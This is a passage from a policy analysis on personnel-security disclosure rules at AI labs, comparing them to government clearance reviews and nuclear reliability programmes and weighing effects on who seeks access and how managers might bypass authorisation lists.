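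Reassignment works only if it is short and unusual. Government reviews can take years. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00844* (Foreman, 2026), the applicant applied for a clearance in October 2022, received the government's list of concerns in December 2025, and was denied in May 2026. For a researcher who missed three years of AI research, returning would have lost most of its value. The lab should set a deadline of a few weeks and follow the 2014 reviewers' recommendation to suspend people only for an actual cause, not for the possibility of finding one.

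Publishing the outcomes of reports could correct exaggerated fears, as long as the lab chooses the right numbers. In the earlier example, a lab's 100 people with access make 1,000 disclosures a year. If two of them lose access as a result, that is 0.2 per cent of reports. But if only 20 of the reports were awkward, and both losses came from those 20, the risk for someone with an awkward contact is 10 per cent. Employees will work this out from gossip, so the lab should publish outcomes for awkward reports separately, without details that identify anyone.

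### Who ends up with access

A demanding duty also affects who seeks access. Defense One's *Get mental health stigmas out of the clearance process* (2023), an opinion article, warns that old attitudes to treatment discourage people from applying for jobs that require a clearance. In the nuclear forces, some people cited mental health during training to avoid being assigned to the programme. At an AI lab, the researchers who decline access may be those with the most relatives abroad or the most complicated private lives, who aren't necessarily less trustworthy or useful.

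Managers have their own reasons to avoid the process. One medical authority in the nuclear forces insisted on reviewing every newcomer's full record, which could delay work by six to eight weeks. Air Force officials told GAO that requiring guards to qualify under two reliability programmes at once had left units short of staff. A research manager with a training run about to start might avoid a similar delay by leaving an engineer off the authorisation list and explaining the method informally.

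The engineer would then know the secret but have no duty to disclose relationships. Neither the 2014 review nor GAO describes managers sharing secrets this way, so the risk is a guess based on managers' incentives. It is probably greatest for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for these secrets than for weights, because protecting them restricts more of people's daily work.

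A burdensome duty can also help by discouraging people from seeking or keeping access they don't need. If ten of the 40 researchers on an access list joined mostly out of curiosity and would rather leave than disclose their relationships, the lab has ten fewer people to protect from spies. The secret is then safer even if the other 30 report no more honestly than before. The 2014 reviewers also favoured a smaller group, recommending that the nuclear programme cover only people with direct access to nuclear systems or a role in commanding them.

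But disclosure is a poor way to choose which ten leave. A merely curious researcher with no foreign ties can stay on the list with almost no paperwork, while an essential one with family in three countries has to fill out many forms. A lab that wants a smaller compartment would do better to make managers justify each name in writing and renew the request every few months. The difficulty of adding someone would then depend on how much the project needs them rather than on whom they know.
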